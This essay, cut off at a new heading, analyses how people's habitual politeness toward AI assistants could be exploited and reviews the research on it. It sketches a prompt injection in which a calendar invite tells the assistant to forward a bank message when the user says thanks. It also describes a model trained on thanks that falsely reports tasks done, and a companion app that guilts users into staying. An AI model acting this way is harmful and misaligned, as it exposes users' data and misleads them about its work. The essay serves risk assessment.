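# How predictable courtesy toward AI assistants can be exploited, and how to assess the risk

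## What the social rituals are and who could exploit them

People tend to be polite to AI assistants. They say hello, put "please" in their requests, thank the software when it has finished and say goodbye before they close the window, roughly as they would with a clerk or a colleague. An assistant here is any software that people address in ordinary language, by voice or in writing, such as a smart speaker, a chatbot like ChatGPT or a companion app that plays the part of a friend. The courtesy is harmless in itself, but because it is predictable, someone could use it in a way that harms the user, or an automated process could come to have the same effect. The user might reveal a private message, lose some money or just lose an hour of the evening.

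### One exchange, move by move

For example, a woman who wants to move a dental appointment opens the assistant on her phone and types "good morning". She asks whether it could please move the appointment to Thursday. The assistant finds a free hour in her calendar and offers to write to the surgery, and she answers "sure, go ahead". When it reports that it has sent the message, she writes "perfect, thanks so much", and then "bye".

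Each of these courtesies reveals something about the user, even to an observer who sees only the words. "Good morning" shows that she has just arrived and is paying attention. "Please" marks a request, and because it usually comes at the beginning or end of one, an observer can anticipate it. "Sure, go ahead" shows that she has agreed to a message she has not read. "Thanks" shows that she considers the job done and has probably stopped looking closely, and it also gives some indication of her satisfaction with the service. "Bye" shows that she is about to leave, so anyone who wants something more from her has about one reply left to get it.

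People read one another this way all the time. The sociologist Erving Goffman opens *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) by observing that people seek information about a newcomer partly to know in advance what to expect of him. He was describing people in a room, but a company with a log of conversations can do the same at leisure, for millions of newcomers at once.

### Ritual, script, anthropomorphism, deference

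From here on, a "social ritual" means a scripted act of courtesy or respect: a greeting, a "please", a "thanks", a goodbye, or the ready assent of "sure, go ahead". The word "scripted" comes from psychology. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) uses Robert Abelson's definition of a script: "a coherent sequence of events expected by the individual", who may be taking part or only watching. An onlooker who knows the script can follow it as well as the participants can.

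Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A user who worries that a curt reply will hurt the assistant is anthropomorphising it, but one who types "thanks" out of habit may not be. Whether people must attribute human qualities to machines to be polite to them is a question addressed by research on "computers are social actors" (CASA), the finding and theory that people apply human social rules to computers.

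Deference means accepting an assistant's word or proposal without checking it. It is easy to confuse with a deferential tone, but a user can show either one without the other. A user who writes "Sorry to bother you, but I think that total is wrong" sounds humble but is not deferring, because she has checked the sum. If she replies "Fine, send it" without reading the message, she is deferring, even though she sounds brusque.

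### Three accounts of why courtesy runs to a pattern

The vocabulary for these rituals comes from Goffman's 1955 essay on face-work, reprinted in his *Interaction Ritual* (1967). He defines "face" as the positive social value that a person claims in an encounter, and calls an act ritual because it shows how worthy of respect the actor thinks he is, or thinks the others are. Such acts come in short sequences. "Excuse me" calls for "certainly", and a lapse that nobody can overlook calls for an apology, then an acceptance, then thanks. Greetings set the roles that people will play during a conversation, and farewells clearly end it. Two rules, self-respect and considerateness, hold these exchanges together. Under them, people mostly let one another's claims stand whether they believe them or not. Someone who is spoken to has to answer, and someone who leaves has to do so without insulting those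 who stay. According to Goffman, people may follow the rules out of affection, pride, fear of a quarrel, or a feeling that the other person has a right to such treatment. His account therefore allows for a user who thanks a machine with no thought for the machine, because she likes to be a person who says thank you.

The linguistic theory of politeness starts from the same idea of face. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) draws on Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico and the English of Britain and the United States, and proposes a universal model to explain why speakers of such unrelated languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. In this model, everyone wants to be liked and approved of (positive face) and to be left free to act (negative face). Many ordinary acts threaten one of these wants, as a request does to the hearer's freedom and a criticism does to their wish for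 approval. Polite wording softens the threat. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) describes positive politeness as affirming the listener with compliments and signs of interest, and negative politeness as playing down the imposition with hedges and indirectness. "Could you please move the dentist" is an example of negative politeness, and "perfect" of positive politeness. The theory also holds that thanking someone acknowledges a debt, and that an offer can put the hearer in debt. A calendar program has no free time to lose, so hedging a request to it does little to spare anyone, but the user may still feel that a favour calls for a return.

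Ellen Langer and her co-authors asked how much people think when they behave in these regular ways. By "mindless" they meant inattentive, not stupid. Mindless behaviour looks considered, but the person misses the details that matter because they are following an old script and not taking in new information. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) recounts one of Langer's favourite illustrations. A cashier noticed that Langer's credit card had no signature and asked her to sign it. The cashier then had her sign the receipt and carefully compared the two signatures, although this check was worthless because Langer had just written both.

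Langer and colleagues described the script for requests as a formula in which a favour plus a reason leads to compliance. If people follow it automatically, the reason only has to sound like one. "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" explains nothing, since making copies is what the machine is for, but it has a "because" in the right place. They expected people to pay attention again when the favour takes real effort or the request has an unfamiliar form. Someone trying to exploit automatic assent would therefore do better to ask for little and to ask in the usual way. How automatic such assent is remained open to argument. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reported four further studies, three of them at copying machines, on whether people think when they answer such requests.

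None of these accounts implies that courtesy is equally predictable in everyone. Langer and colleagues conceded that their notion of a normal-looking letter fitted only people like themselves, and supposed that people have different scripts depending on their dealings with institutions. *Politeness and impoliteness* (Brown, 2017) describes a similar shift in politeness research, from studying linguistic forms to studying politeness as something people negotiate in a particular conversation and culture. So "users say please" can only describe some users, in some languages, with some devices. An exploiter, however, needs only a habit that is common among the users of one product.

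### How a chatbot is trained, and what tools add

A modern chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a plausible continuation of what came before. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing, most of it by people for other people. The model learns courtesies from this text too, such as that "you're welcome" often follows "thank you". Developers then train it on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer.

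Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, or from paid raters who pick the better of two answers. It can also come from users, through a thumbs-up button or some measure of whether they seemed pleased. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the score.

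The reward signal is a proxy for what the developers want, and the two can differ. People like to hear that they are right, so a signal based on their approval can push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. But a conversation does not normally retrain the model while it is happening. A user's "thanks" can affect a later version only if the developer collects it, or something computed from it, and trains on that.

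On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, calls external tools such as a calendar or a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating these steps until the task is finished. When the assistant moved the dental appointment, the model wrote a request in a fixed format, the harness carried it out in the calendar, and the model received the outcome as text.

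Tools increase the risk in two ways. A mistake can now have effects outside the conversation, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The model also reads a lot of text that the user didn't write. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the user's emails all arrive as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction it should follow from a sentence in an email. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in material the assistant will read, so that it obeys someone other than its user. Older voice assistants instead match spoken phrases to commands and to small voice apps, many of them made by outside developers, so their weak point is how they select an app based on what a person says.

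### Who could exploit the pattern

An outside attacker is someone other than the user or the company that runs the assistant. Suppose such an attacker sends the woman with the dental appointment a calendar invitation, with an instruction in its description for the assistant to forward the latest message from her bank the next time she says thank you. The assistant reads the invitation while looking for a free hour, but nothing happens until she thanks it for the result.

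The operator is the company or person who deploys an assistant and sets how it behaves. Operators already have the logs and write the standing instructions, so they can exploit users' courtesy without breaking into anything. They may do this without bad intentions, by setting a target for time spent in the app and keeping any change that increases it. For example, a companion app might answer every "good night" with "oh, already? I was about to tell you something".

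Unlike the other possible exploiters, the model can exploit courtesy without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer counts users' thanks as a mark of success and trains the model on the count. Users thank the model when it says "all done!", but ask another question when it says "I sent the message, but the surgery has not confirmed." Over many rounds of training, the model says "all done!" more often, including when the job is not done. "Exploitation" here describes the effect on users, who give approval and get worse service for it, and does not require the model to have a motive.

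### Cue and obligation

All these parties can use a ritual as a cue or as an obligation. A cue signals to an attacker, an operator or a model that a certain moment has come, as with the planted instruction triggered by "thank you". When a ritual is used as an obligation, the user gives something up because she feels bound to answer, repay or comply. Suppose a budgeting assistant opens with "I'll be honest, pensions confuse me too. What do you earn?" It has offered a confidence, and under the norm of reciprocity, the rule that people return favours and confidences, the user may feel that she owes one back.

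An older way to exploit courtesy is to make someone feel obliged. Goffman noted that street salesmen will put on an act that will embarrass them unless the customer buys, and that a considerate customer may buy just to spare them. More generally, he argued that if people reliably do something to save face, someone else can deliberately provoke it for gain. For example, someone who expects praise in reply to modesty can act modest to get compliments, and someone who expects forgiveness can offend others safely.

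The distinction between a cue and an obligation determines what evidence would count. A cue works whether or not the user feels anything, so a planted instruction will still fire if she says "thanks" from habit. Assessing that risk requires knowing how often and when users say the word, and whether politeness adds anything, since waiting for "yes" or "OK" might work as well. An obligation works only on a person who feels it. Counting polite words reveals little about that, so someone has to compare what people give up with and without the pressure. The remedies differ too. Software can prevent a stray word from setting off an action, but no such filter helps a user who stays in a conversation because leaving seems rude.

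A single ritual can provide both a cue and an obligation within a few seconds. When a user says "good night" to a companion app, she signals that she is about to leave, and the app's reply then exploits her reluctance to walk away while someone is still talking. Ready agreement can also do both. "Sure, go ahead" marks the moment she stopped checking, and she may have said it because questioning a helpful offer felt rude.

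Assessors first confirm that people treat assistants with predictable courtesy and measure how often they do. They then test each way of exploiting the habit, from attacks triggered by a polite word to models that learn from thanks, before scoring the risks and choosing defences.

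## Judging whether the behaviour is real: experiments on social responses to computers

Users can write politely to an assistant without feeling any obligation to it, so someone has to test whether people will be lenient with a machine, or do work for it, as they would for a person. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the early 1990s. The first results were very clear, and researchers relied on them a good deal, but later attempts to repeat them have gone badly enough that an assessor can't assume the effect is real.

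The best-known experiments came from Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass sum up the work as "media equal real life". The claim covers television as well as computers, the subject of CASA ("computers are social actors"). Reeves and Nass apply it even to people who know that media are not real life. The researchers took a published finding about how people treat one another, replaced "person" with "computer", and ran the experiment again.

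### Rating a computer to its face

As mayor of New York, Ed Koch liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Reeves and Nass point out that most people would tell him he was doing well, but that the same people might be less kind to a pollster. The pollster would also hear a wider range of opinions, because nearly everyone gives the mayor the same answer. Politeness should therefore raise the average of a set of ratings and narrow their spread.

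Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, looked for both signs in ratings of a computer. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part in the first study, ten to a group. Each used a text-only computer that presented twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and asked how much the student already knew about each one. The students believed the program was choosing facts to suit them from a stock of a thousand, but everyone got the same twenty in the same order.

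Participants then took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions. The computer went through each answer, marked the same eight correct for every participant, and praised its own teaching. After a correct answer, for example, it displayed a message that it had provided very useful facts and had therefore performed extremely well. This made it obvious what a polite person would say if asked. The researchers removed other human cues as far as they could. The computer had no face or voice, and its text referred to "this computer", never to "I".

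Finally, the participants rated the sessions on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly". One group did this on the computer that had just taught them, another on an identical computer in a different room, and a third on paper. Nass and colleagues found that people who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either other group. A second study used computers that spoke and another thirty people, and produced the same pattern. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the average ratings for the text version as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one.

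The comparison isolates politeness because everyone had the same lesson, the same invented score and the same questions. Opinions of the teaching should therefore have been about equal across the groups, which differed only in where people gave their answers. If people simply report what they think, their ratings shouldn't depend on where they give them. The paper group also provides evidence against the possibility that something about the second computer or its room lowered the ratings there.

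The two controls don't rule out one alternative to good manners as the explanation. People in the same-computer group continued at the screen where they had just read the praise, while the others had to turn to something new, and that small interruption may have been enough to make them more critical.

The samples were also tiny, with ten people in each group. The gap between 5.6 and 4.5 is about one and a half standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ), which is huge for an effect of this kind. With groups this small, only a huge gap is likely to be statistically significant, so small experiments that report an effect tend to exaggerate it.

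### Returning a favour

Giving a kind rating takes little effort. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people would also do some work for a computer that had helped them. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Everyone first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. Participants then did a seemingly unrelated task, comparing colours on a screen, supposedly to help a computer build a palette that matched human perception. They could stop whenever they liked. Half did this task on the computer that had run the search and half on an identical one.

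Among people who had received good help, those who then worked for the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to another machine. They also worked longer, 104 seconds against 60, and made fewer mistakes. General gratitude can't explain this, since someone merely in a good mood after a successful search should work as hard for the second computer as for the first. People whose search had gone poorly made more mistakes when they worked for the computer they had searched with than when they worked for a different one. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation.

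This is the closest any of the early experiments came to measuring an obligation, because helping took participants time and effort. Whether a similar sense of obligation can draw out private information needs a separate test. The report is also only a couple of pages long, and some of its statistics look wrong. It gives a t-value of 14.60 for the number of comparisons participants made. With groups of this size, that would mean the two groups barely overlapped, which is hard to believe for a voluntary chore. The figure may be a different statistic that was mislabelled.

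The effect also seems to depend on culture. In *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, a set of lecture slides, Nass reports that a repeat of the experiment in Japan found the same attitudes toward the computers but no difference in how much people did for them. He suspected that Japanese participants saw two computers of the same brand as members of one group, so he ran the study again with computers of the same brand and of different brands. He concluded that a brand can mark a computer as part of a group. If the same is true of assistants, a favour from a company's phone app might create some goodwill toward its kitchen speaker too.

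### Automatic scripts and the rival explanations

Nass and Moon explained such results with Langer's idea of mindlessness. When a computer uses words, takes turns and fills a human role such as tutor, these cues prompt users to follow a script for dealing with people and overlook the signs that the computer is not a person. On this account, users can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

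Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary reason. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people could safely follow the rule "When in doubt, treat it as human." The two explanations are in some tension, because people can learn new scripts, while an evolved reflex should stay much the same from one decade to the next. Much of the later argument about CASA depends on which explanation its defenders want to keep.

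The obvious rival explanation is sincere anthropomorphism, meaning that participants were kind to the computer because they thought it could take offence. In an early talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described his results as anthropomorphism among people who knew computers well, but he and his co-authors later rejected that explanation. Reeves and Nass had chosen participants who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, and when they explained the politeness result afterwards, every participant denied having gone easy on a machine. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, have since revived the idea in two forms, mindless and mindful, which they treat as complementary. The dispute is partly about how to define anthropomorphism. If it can happen without a conscious belief, a participant's denial no longer counts against it.

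Another possibility is that people were being polite to the programmer. The experiment gives fairly good evidence against this. When Reeves and Nass asked the participants who had used two computers, they all assumed that the same person had programmed both, so courtesy to that programmer should have raised both machines' ratings equally. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested the idea directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. Everyone had an identical session, but some participants were told they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which is hard to explain if people who use a computer already have its programmer in mind.

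Participants in the politeness studies probably weren't deliberately trying to please the experimenter, because none of them guessed that the studies concerned politeness or that the number of computers mattered. They thought the topic was learning with computers. They may still have had a general wish to be nice in a laboratory, but that should have raised the ratings in every group.

The case against these rival explanations is weaker where it relies on what participants said about themselves. Reeves and Nass hold that people can't report their own social responses to machines, so they discount participants' denials that they were polite. Yet they use the fact that nobody reported thinking of the programmer or pretending that the computer was a person as evidence against these explanations. The arguments based on the experiments' design are stronger, but they depend on the basic result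 being real.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Replications have had mixed results. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula tested social responses to websites in 2010, and Heyselaar lists their paper among those that found people treating a newer technology socially. An online atlas of replications records one attempt to replicate the work of Nass and colleagues, a 2020 study of robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch, and marks it as failed.

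Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) retested the reciprocity result in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be to someone stranded in a desert, and a computer then offered to look up more information. In the helpful version, it appeared to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds, gave relevant advice and awarded the participant a score of 47 out of 50. In the unhelpful version, it stopped after two seconds, offered trivia about the history of flashlights and awarded a score of 13. In both versions, the computer then asked for help ranking colours. The number of rankings people did for it did not differ significantly between the two versions.

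This failure is less damaging than it looks. Gerritsen and colleagues had no group that switched to a different computer, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because if people reward good help and punish bad help, the gap between the two versions should have been especially wide. The bigger problem is that the 54 people in the analysis varied so much, doing 10.9 rankings on average with a standard deviation of 11.5. With that much variation, a true difference of five, about what Fogg and Nass had found, would be missed more often than not. The researchers had also removed seven people as outliers for doing a very large number of favours, though those seven might have been the most informative about whether people do favours for computers.

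Heyselaar's replication is harder to dismiss. She rebuilt the politeness experiment from the original scripts, including the false claim about a thousand facts and the self-praise, and ran it in 2022 with 132 participants from a Dutch university's database. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or a different one, and the spread of the ratings didn't differ either.

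She had chosen a sample size that gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. With ten people per group, as in the original study, the chance would be less than one in five. Her results rule out anything close to the gap found in the 1990s, but they are consistent with a small politeness effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

Heyselaar attributes the difference to novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. Such machines were no longer new by 2022. She cites studies in which children's extra learning from a robot tutor shrank after three weeks, and people who chatted with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likeable each time. She also sorts earlier CASA experiments by the age of the technology.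 The effect appeared with a talking car in 2005, a lost robot that asked for help in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021.

That sorting is not very convincing. Robots count as new in 2016 and as familiar five years later, and the title of the 2003 "chatbot" paper describes experiments with web and telephone surveys. More importantly, Heyselaar did not measure novelty. Her experiment compares one group of Dutch students with a much smaller group of Californians from decades earlier, and it can't show whether a real effect faded or the original result was mostly luck. If novelty caused the effect, an assessor should expect people to treat a new kind of assistant socially at first, then less so as it becomes familiar. A lucky result in 1999 would give no reason to expect even the initial effect.

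Heyselaar herself suggests one of several replies open to defenders of CASA. People now assume that computers share data, she says, so her participants may have thought the first machine would see what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The averages fit this suggestion fairly well. Compared with the 1990s, ratings on the same computer hardly changed, while ratings on the different computer rose to about the same level. But the Dutch students may simply have liked the lesson more. A group answering on paper might have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Heyselaar left it out because the change of medium could itself affect the ratings.

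*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) offers another possible explanation for her results, although it was published before them. They argue that CASA covers only technologies that show enough social cues and that people perceive as a source of communication rather than a channel to other people. In 2022, a desktop computer was mainly a way to reach other people and services, so the theory may no longer cover it but may still cover a chatbot. They also propose that people have developed scripts specifically for media. Someone who has used phone menus and voice assistants for years may respond to a new one without thinking, but with a script they would never use with a person. They also note that the studies that found no effect didn't establish whether participants were acting mindlessly.

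Each of these replies involves a concession. Reeves and Nass had claimed that everyone, including experts, responds socially to media, even to plain text on a plain screen, and Heyselaar's result is strong evidence against that claim. The revised theory is more plausible but harder to test, because Gambino and colleagues concede that nobody can say in general how many cues are "enough". If people don't respond socially to a technology, a defender of the theory can always conclude that it had too few cues. CASA is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a new assistant, but they still need to be tested by experiment.

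### Politeness toward chatbots

Chatbots have far more of the relevant cues than the Stanford tutor did. They converse freely, refer to themselves as "I" and respond to whatever the user writes. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of text tasks with a conversational AI. Participants were randomly assigned to see no icon for the AI, a robot or a human face. The researchers measured politeness by linguistic markers in what participants wrote. Politeness declined as the conversation went on, rose again at the start of a second task, and declined faster than in a set of conversations between people. Participants who saw the human face stayed polite for longer.

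The avatar result is the strongest of these, because random assignment makes the picture the likely cause. The comparison with people is weaker because it relies on an existing dataset of human conversations, in which the tasks and speakers may also have differed. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report in *No Universal Courtesy* that the experiment took place between May and July 2024 and used a single model that the researchers did not name, so users of current assistants may behave differently.

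Neither side of the CASA debate fully explains the pattern. People are polite to an AI, and stay polite longer when it has a face, which is roughly what CASA predicts. But their politeness fades sooner than it does with a person, which suggests that they don't apply the human script in full. Novelty doesn't explain everything either. Frequent AI users looked less polite in the raw data, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Politeness also recovered at the start of the second task, which suggests that some of it is specific to starting an interaction, much as people greet a shop assistant before saying what they need.

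Lazebnik and colleagues also studied the wording of messages, whereas Nass and his co-authors at Stanford studied whether people bias their judgement in a computer's favour. Someone can write "please" in every message and still rate the assistant poorly. The 2025 result is therefore mainly evidence about politeness as a cue, and it leaves open whether chatbot users feel any obligation.

Smaller recent studies point in different directions. In an experiment run by Hu and colleagues and described by Mehta and colleagues, 25 students at one institution used ChatGPT by voice and by text. The students used more polite language when they spoke, and rated the system as more conscious. Reeves and Nass had found that voices made no difference to politeness, though the computer voices in their 1990s laboratory could not hold a conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-replication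 of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a warm, conversational style. The style still made people feel more as if they were dealing with a social being, but the effects were generally smaller than before. Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CASA renovations*, found that social cues in a rental app improved people's attitudes to the electric scooters it rented out, possibly because the cues made the scooters seem more human. This supports the idea that goodwill can spread from an interface to the product behind it, but the app was not a modern chatbot.

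People may also be polite to language models because they expect better answers, a rival explanation that the early researchers didn't have to consider. Mehta and colleagues tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and found that polite prompts improved the average quality of answers by up to 11 per cent, although the effect varied by language and model. van Duijn and colleagues describe an earlier study in English, Chinese and Japanese in which rude prompts tended to make answers worse, while exaggerated politeness brought no reliable gain. A user who has heard about such findings may write "please" just to get a better result, as she would add a keyword to a search. An attacker can observe her habit just as easily, but she feels no obligation to the machine.

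### Running the test on a current assistant

An assessor should therefore repeat the experiment with the product being assessed and the people who use it. The rating task is easy to adapt because many assistants already ask users to rate them. Half the participants give their rating in the chat, and the other half give it on a separate form that they know goes to an independent researcher. Afterwards, the assessor asks all participants whether they thought the assistant could see their answers, to check Heyselaar's concern about connected machines.

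The gap between chat and form ratings is hard to interpret without two comparison groups. One group should do the same task with a human helper over text, and the other with a plain tool such as a search box and a results page. In each group, half the ratings should be collected where the work took place and half on the form. The human group shows how lenient people are when politeness is certainly at work. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants did more to engage and appease an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer, so a real effect with a machine may still be a weak one. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, also used a laboratory experiment to challenge the claim that people treat humans and computers alike. The search tool group shows whether the change of place alone lowers ratings. If its users also give lower ratings on the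 form, the assessor should subtract that gap from the assistant's.

Ratings measure only a concession that takes little effort, so a second task should ask for more, as Fogg and Nass did. The assistant helps the user with something, and then either that assistant or an unfamiliar one asks the user to label a few pictures. The assessor records how many pictures each person labels and how long they keep going. The unfamiliar assistant should come from a different company, because users may treat all assistants from one brand as a single group.

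The samples have to be much larger than those in the early experiments. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes nearly 400 per group. Comparing the difference found with the assistant to the difference found with a human takes even more people. The participants should match the product's users in age and language, and the assessor should report results for new and experienced users separately.

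The same people should then come back over several weeks, long enough for any novelty to wear off. They should start some new tasks in each session, because politeness may return at the start of a task even after fading during the previous one. A new voice, avatar or model is a reason to repeat the test, because it may bring back an effect that had worn off.

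## Counting how often users are polite, grateful or deferential

The risk from a planted instruction triggered by "thank you" depends on how often people use such words, and the published figures seem to conflict. Most people tell pollsters that they are polite to AI, but when researchers had a language model classify a quarter of a million real conversations, it labeled only about one in seventeen polite.

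### What people tell pollsters

In November 2026, *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) also reported that some Britons apologise to it. The polling company Ipsos (2025) had found almost the same level of politeness the year before, when it asked British adults how often they used polite language, such as "please" and "thank you", with virtual assistants, chatbots or AI tools. Of the 1,807 people aged 16 to 75 to whom the question applied, 67 per cent answered "always" or "sometimes", and about a quarter answered "hardly ever" or "never". Because Ipsos combined the top two answers, the 67 per cent doesn't distinguish people who are always polite from those who are only sometimes polite. The company's summary, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, rounds the figure up to "three in four", which is correct only if people who said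 they didn't know are excluded.

Fewer users report being polite when the question is stricter. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in June and July 2025, and 43 per cent said they "regularly" say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. According to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, those three nationalities had the lowest figures. The highest were 55.5 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 54.1 per cent in Mexico and 50.2 per cent in India, according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025).

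The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reported a poll of 1,500 UK adults by the card company Moonpig, which found that only 23 per cent thank AI tools such as ChatGPT. Moonpig asked only about thanks, and many of the adults it polled may never use a chatbot. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots. If the British share is similar, 23 per cent of adults would be about 46 per cent of chatbot users.

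Polls of similar people can disagree widely. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey by its publisher, Future, in which 67 per cent of American AI users said they were always polite to it. Talker Research questioned 2,000 American office workers who use AI, and 86 per cent said they use "please" and "thank you" with it, but only 27 per cent said they do so every single time. "Always" and "every single time" mean the same thing, so the 40-point gap suggests that many people who choose "always" mean something closer to "usually". Polls like these establish that many users are in the habit of being polite to AI, but they are a poor guide to how often those users write polite words.

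### Labelling a quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, the public website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, wrote the labelling instructions but did not read the conversations. Anthropic ran the instructions through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to read each conversation, and released only grouped results. Each conversation received one of five labels for how the user addressed the assistant.

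| Label | What the model had to look for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with nothing to soften them and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual polite words | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedges or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile language | 0.9% |
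| Deferential | So much apology or hedging that the user gives up her own authority | 0.4% |

The polite and deferential conversations together make up 6 per cent of the total, or about 15,000. "Deferential" here describes only the user's tone, as in "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly", not whether the user actually defers.

The labels have had little testing. For each measure, the researchers took ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and labelled them by hand. They then compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At first the two sets of labels agreed 56 per cent of the time. The researchers reworded the labelling instructions wherever the labels differed, and repeated this until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten conversations.

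The researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those ten conversations, so agreement on them is very weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million. Even a perfect score on ten fresh conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as 74 per cent. The sample may also have contained no courtesy at all. If WildChat's users are about as polite as Claude's, ten random conversations have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.94^10) of including at least one that is polite or deferential.

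Small labelling errors matter here because blunt conversations far outnumber polite ones. If 5 per cent of the conversations labelled blunt were really polite, the polite share would rise from 5.6 to 9.7 per cent. Mistakes in the other direction would lower it. The model may also have labelled unclear cases blunt. On some of their numerical scales, Shao and colleagues changed the range from 1–5 to 1–6 to make the model less likely to default to the middle value, 3. They say they could not check the labels directly against the Claude.ai conversations, and they expect that a small number are wrong.

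Each conversation also gets a single label for everything the user wrote. Suppose a user gives nine bare orders and finishes with "thanks". Most of the conversation fits "blunt", but the last word fits "polite", and the instructions contain no rule for weighing them. An attacker waiting for "thanks" needs it only once, so the share of conversations that contain a usable courtesy could well be higher than 6 per cent.

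The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agentic products, which use tools for longer tasks and so pose a greater risk. Their users might be terser because they are delegating work, or they might say "great, go ahead" at every step, and the Claude.ai figures don't show which.

### How the polls and the logs can both be right

Ipsos counted people, whereas Shao and colleagues counted conversations, so their figures can differ widely even if everyone answered the survey truthfully. If the 67 per cent of people who say they are at least sometimes polite were polite in one conversation out of eleven, about 6 per cent of all conversations would be polite.

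A random sample of conversations also gives more weight to people who have more of them. In a group of 100 users, 70 might always be polite but open only one conversation in two weeks, while the other 30 are never polite and open 35 each. Only about 6 per cent of the conversations would then be polite, although 70 per cent of the users always are. Real usage is unlikely to be so lopsided, but a weaker tendency for heavy users to be terse would have a similar effect. Lazebnik and colleagues found that frequent users were less polite before adjusting for other differences.

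These explanations work less well for people who claim to be polite every time. If 27 per cent of Claude's users were always polite, and used it as much as everyone else, at least 27 per cent of conversations would be polite, over four times the share that got the label. Some of the gap may arise because American office workers aren't typical of Claude's users. Some of it probably comes from memory, since few people keep track of how they word hundreds of prompts, and someone who thinks of herself as polite is likely to answer accordingly.

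Users' reports of swearing suggest that flattering self-report isn't the whole explanation, because people who wanted to look good would admit to less. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by the company Tidio in which most users said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and many were both polite and rude in the same conversation. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes a lower figure from message logs, in a study by the analytics company Searchable, which found that 33 per cent of American users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude within a year. The periods differ, since Tidio asked whether people had ever done it, but these figures show no sign that people hide their bad manners from pollsters.

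Searchable counted words in eight million real messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, although several news reports called the study a survey. Its results show that two honest counts of the same behaviour can differ widely. A third of users had been abusive, but only 19.1 in every 10,000 words were derogatory.

The one-third figure is also compatible with the 0.9 per cent of Claude.ai conversations labelled "rude". If every conversation had an independent 0.9 per cent chance of being rude, a user would have a one-in-three chance of at least one rude conversation after about 45 of them, which is less than one a week over a year. The match is only rough, because Searchable counted particular words on three chatbots, while the Claude.ai label covers hostility in general. Abuse also doesn't occur at random. More than half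 of the abusive messages came after the chatbot ignored an instruction, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request, according to 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*.

### Counting polite words prompt by prompt

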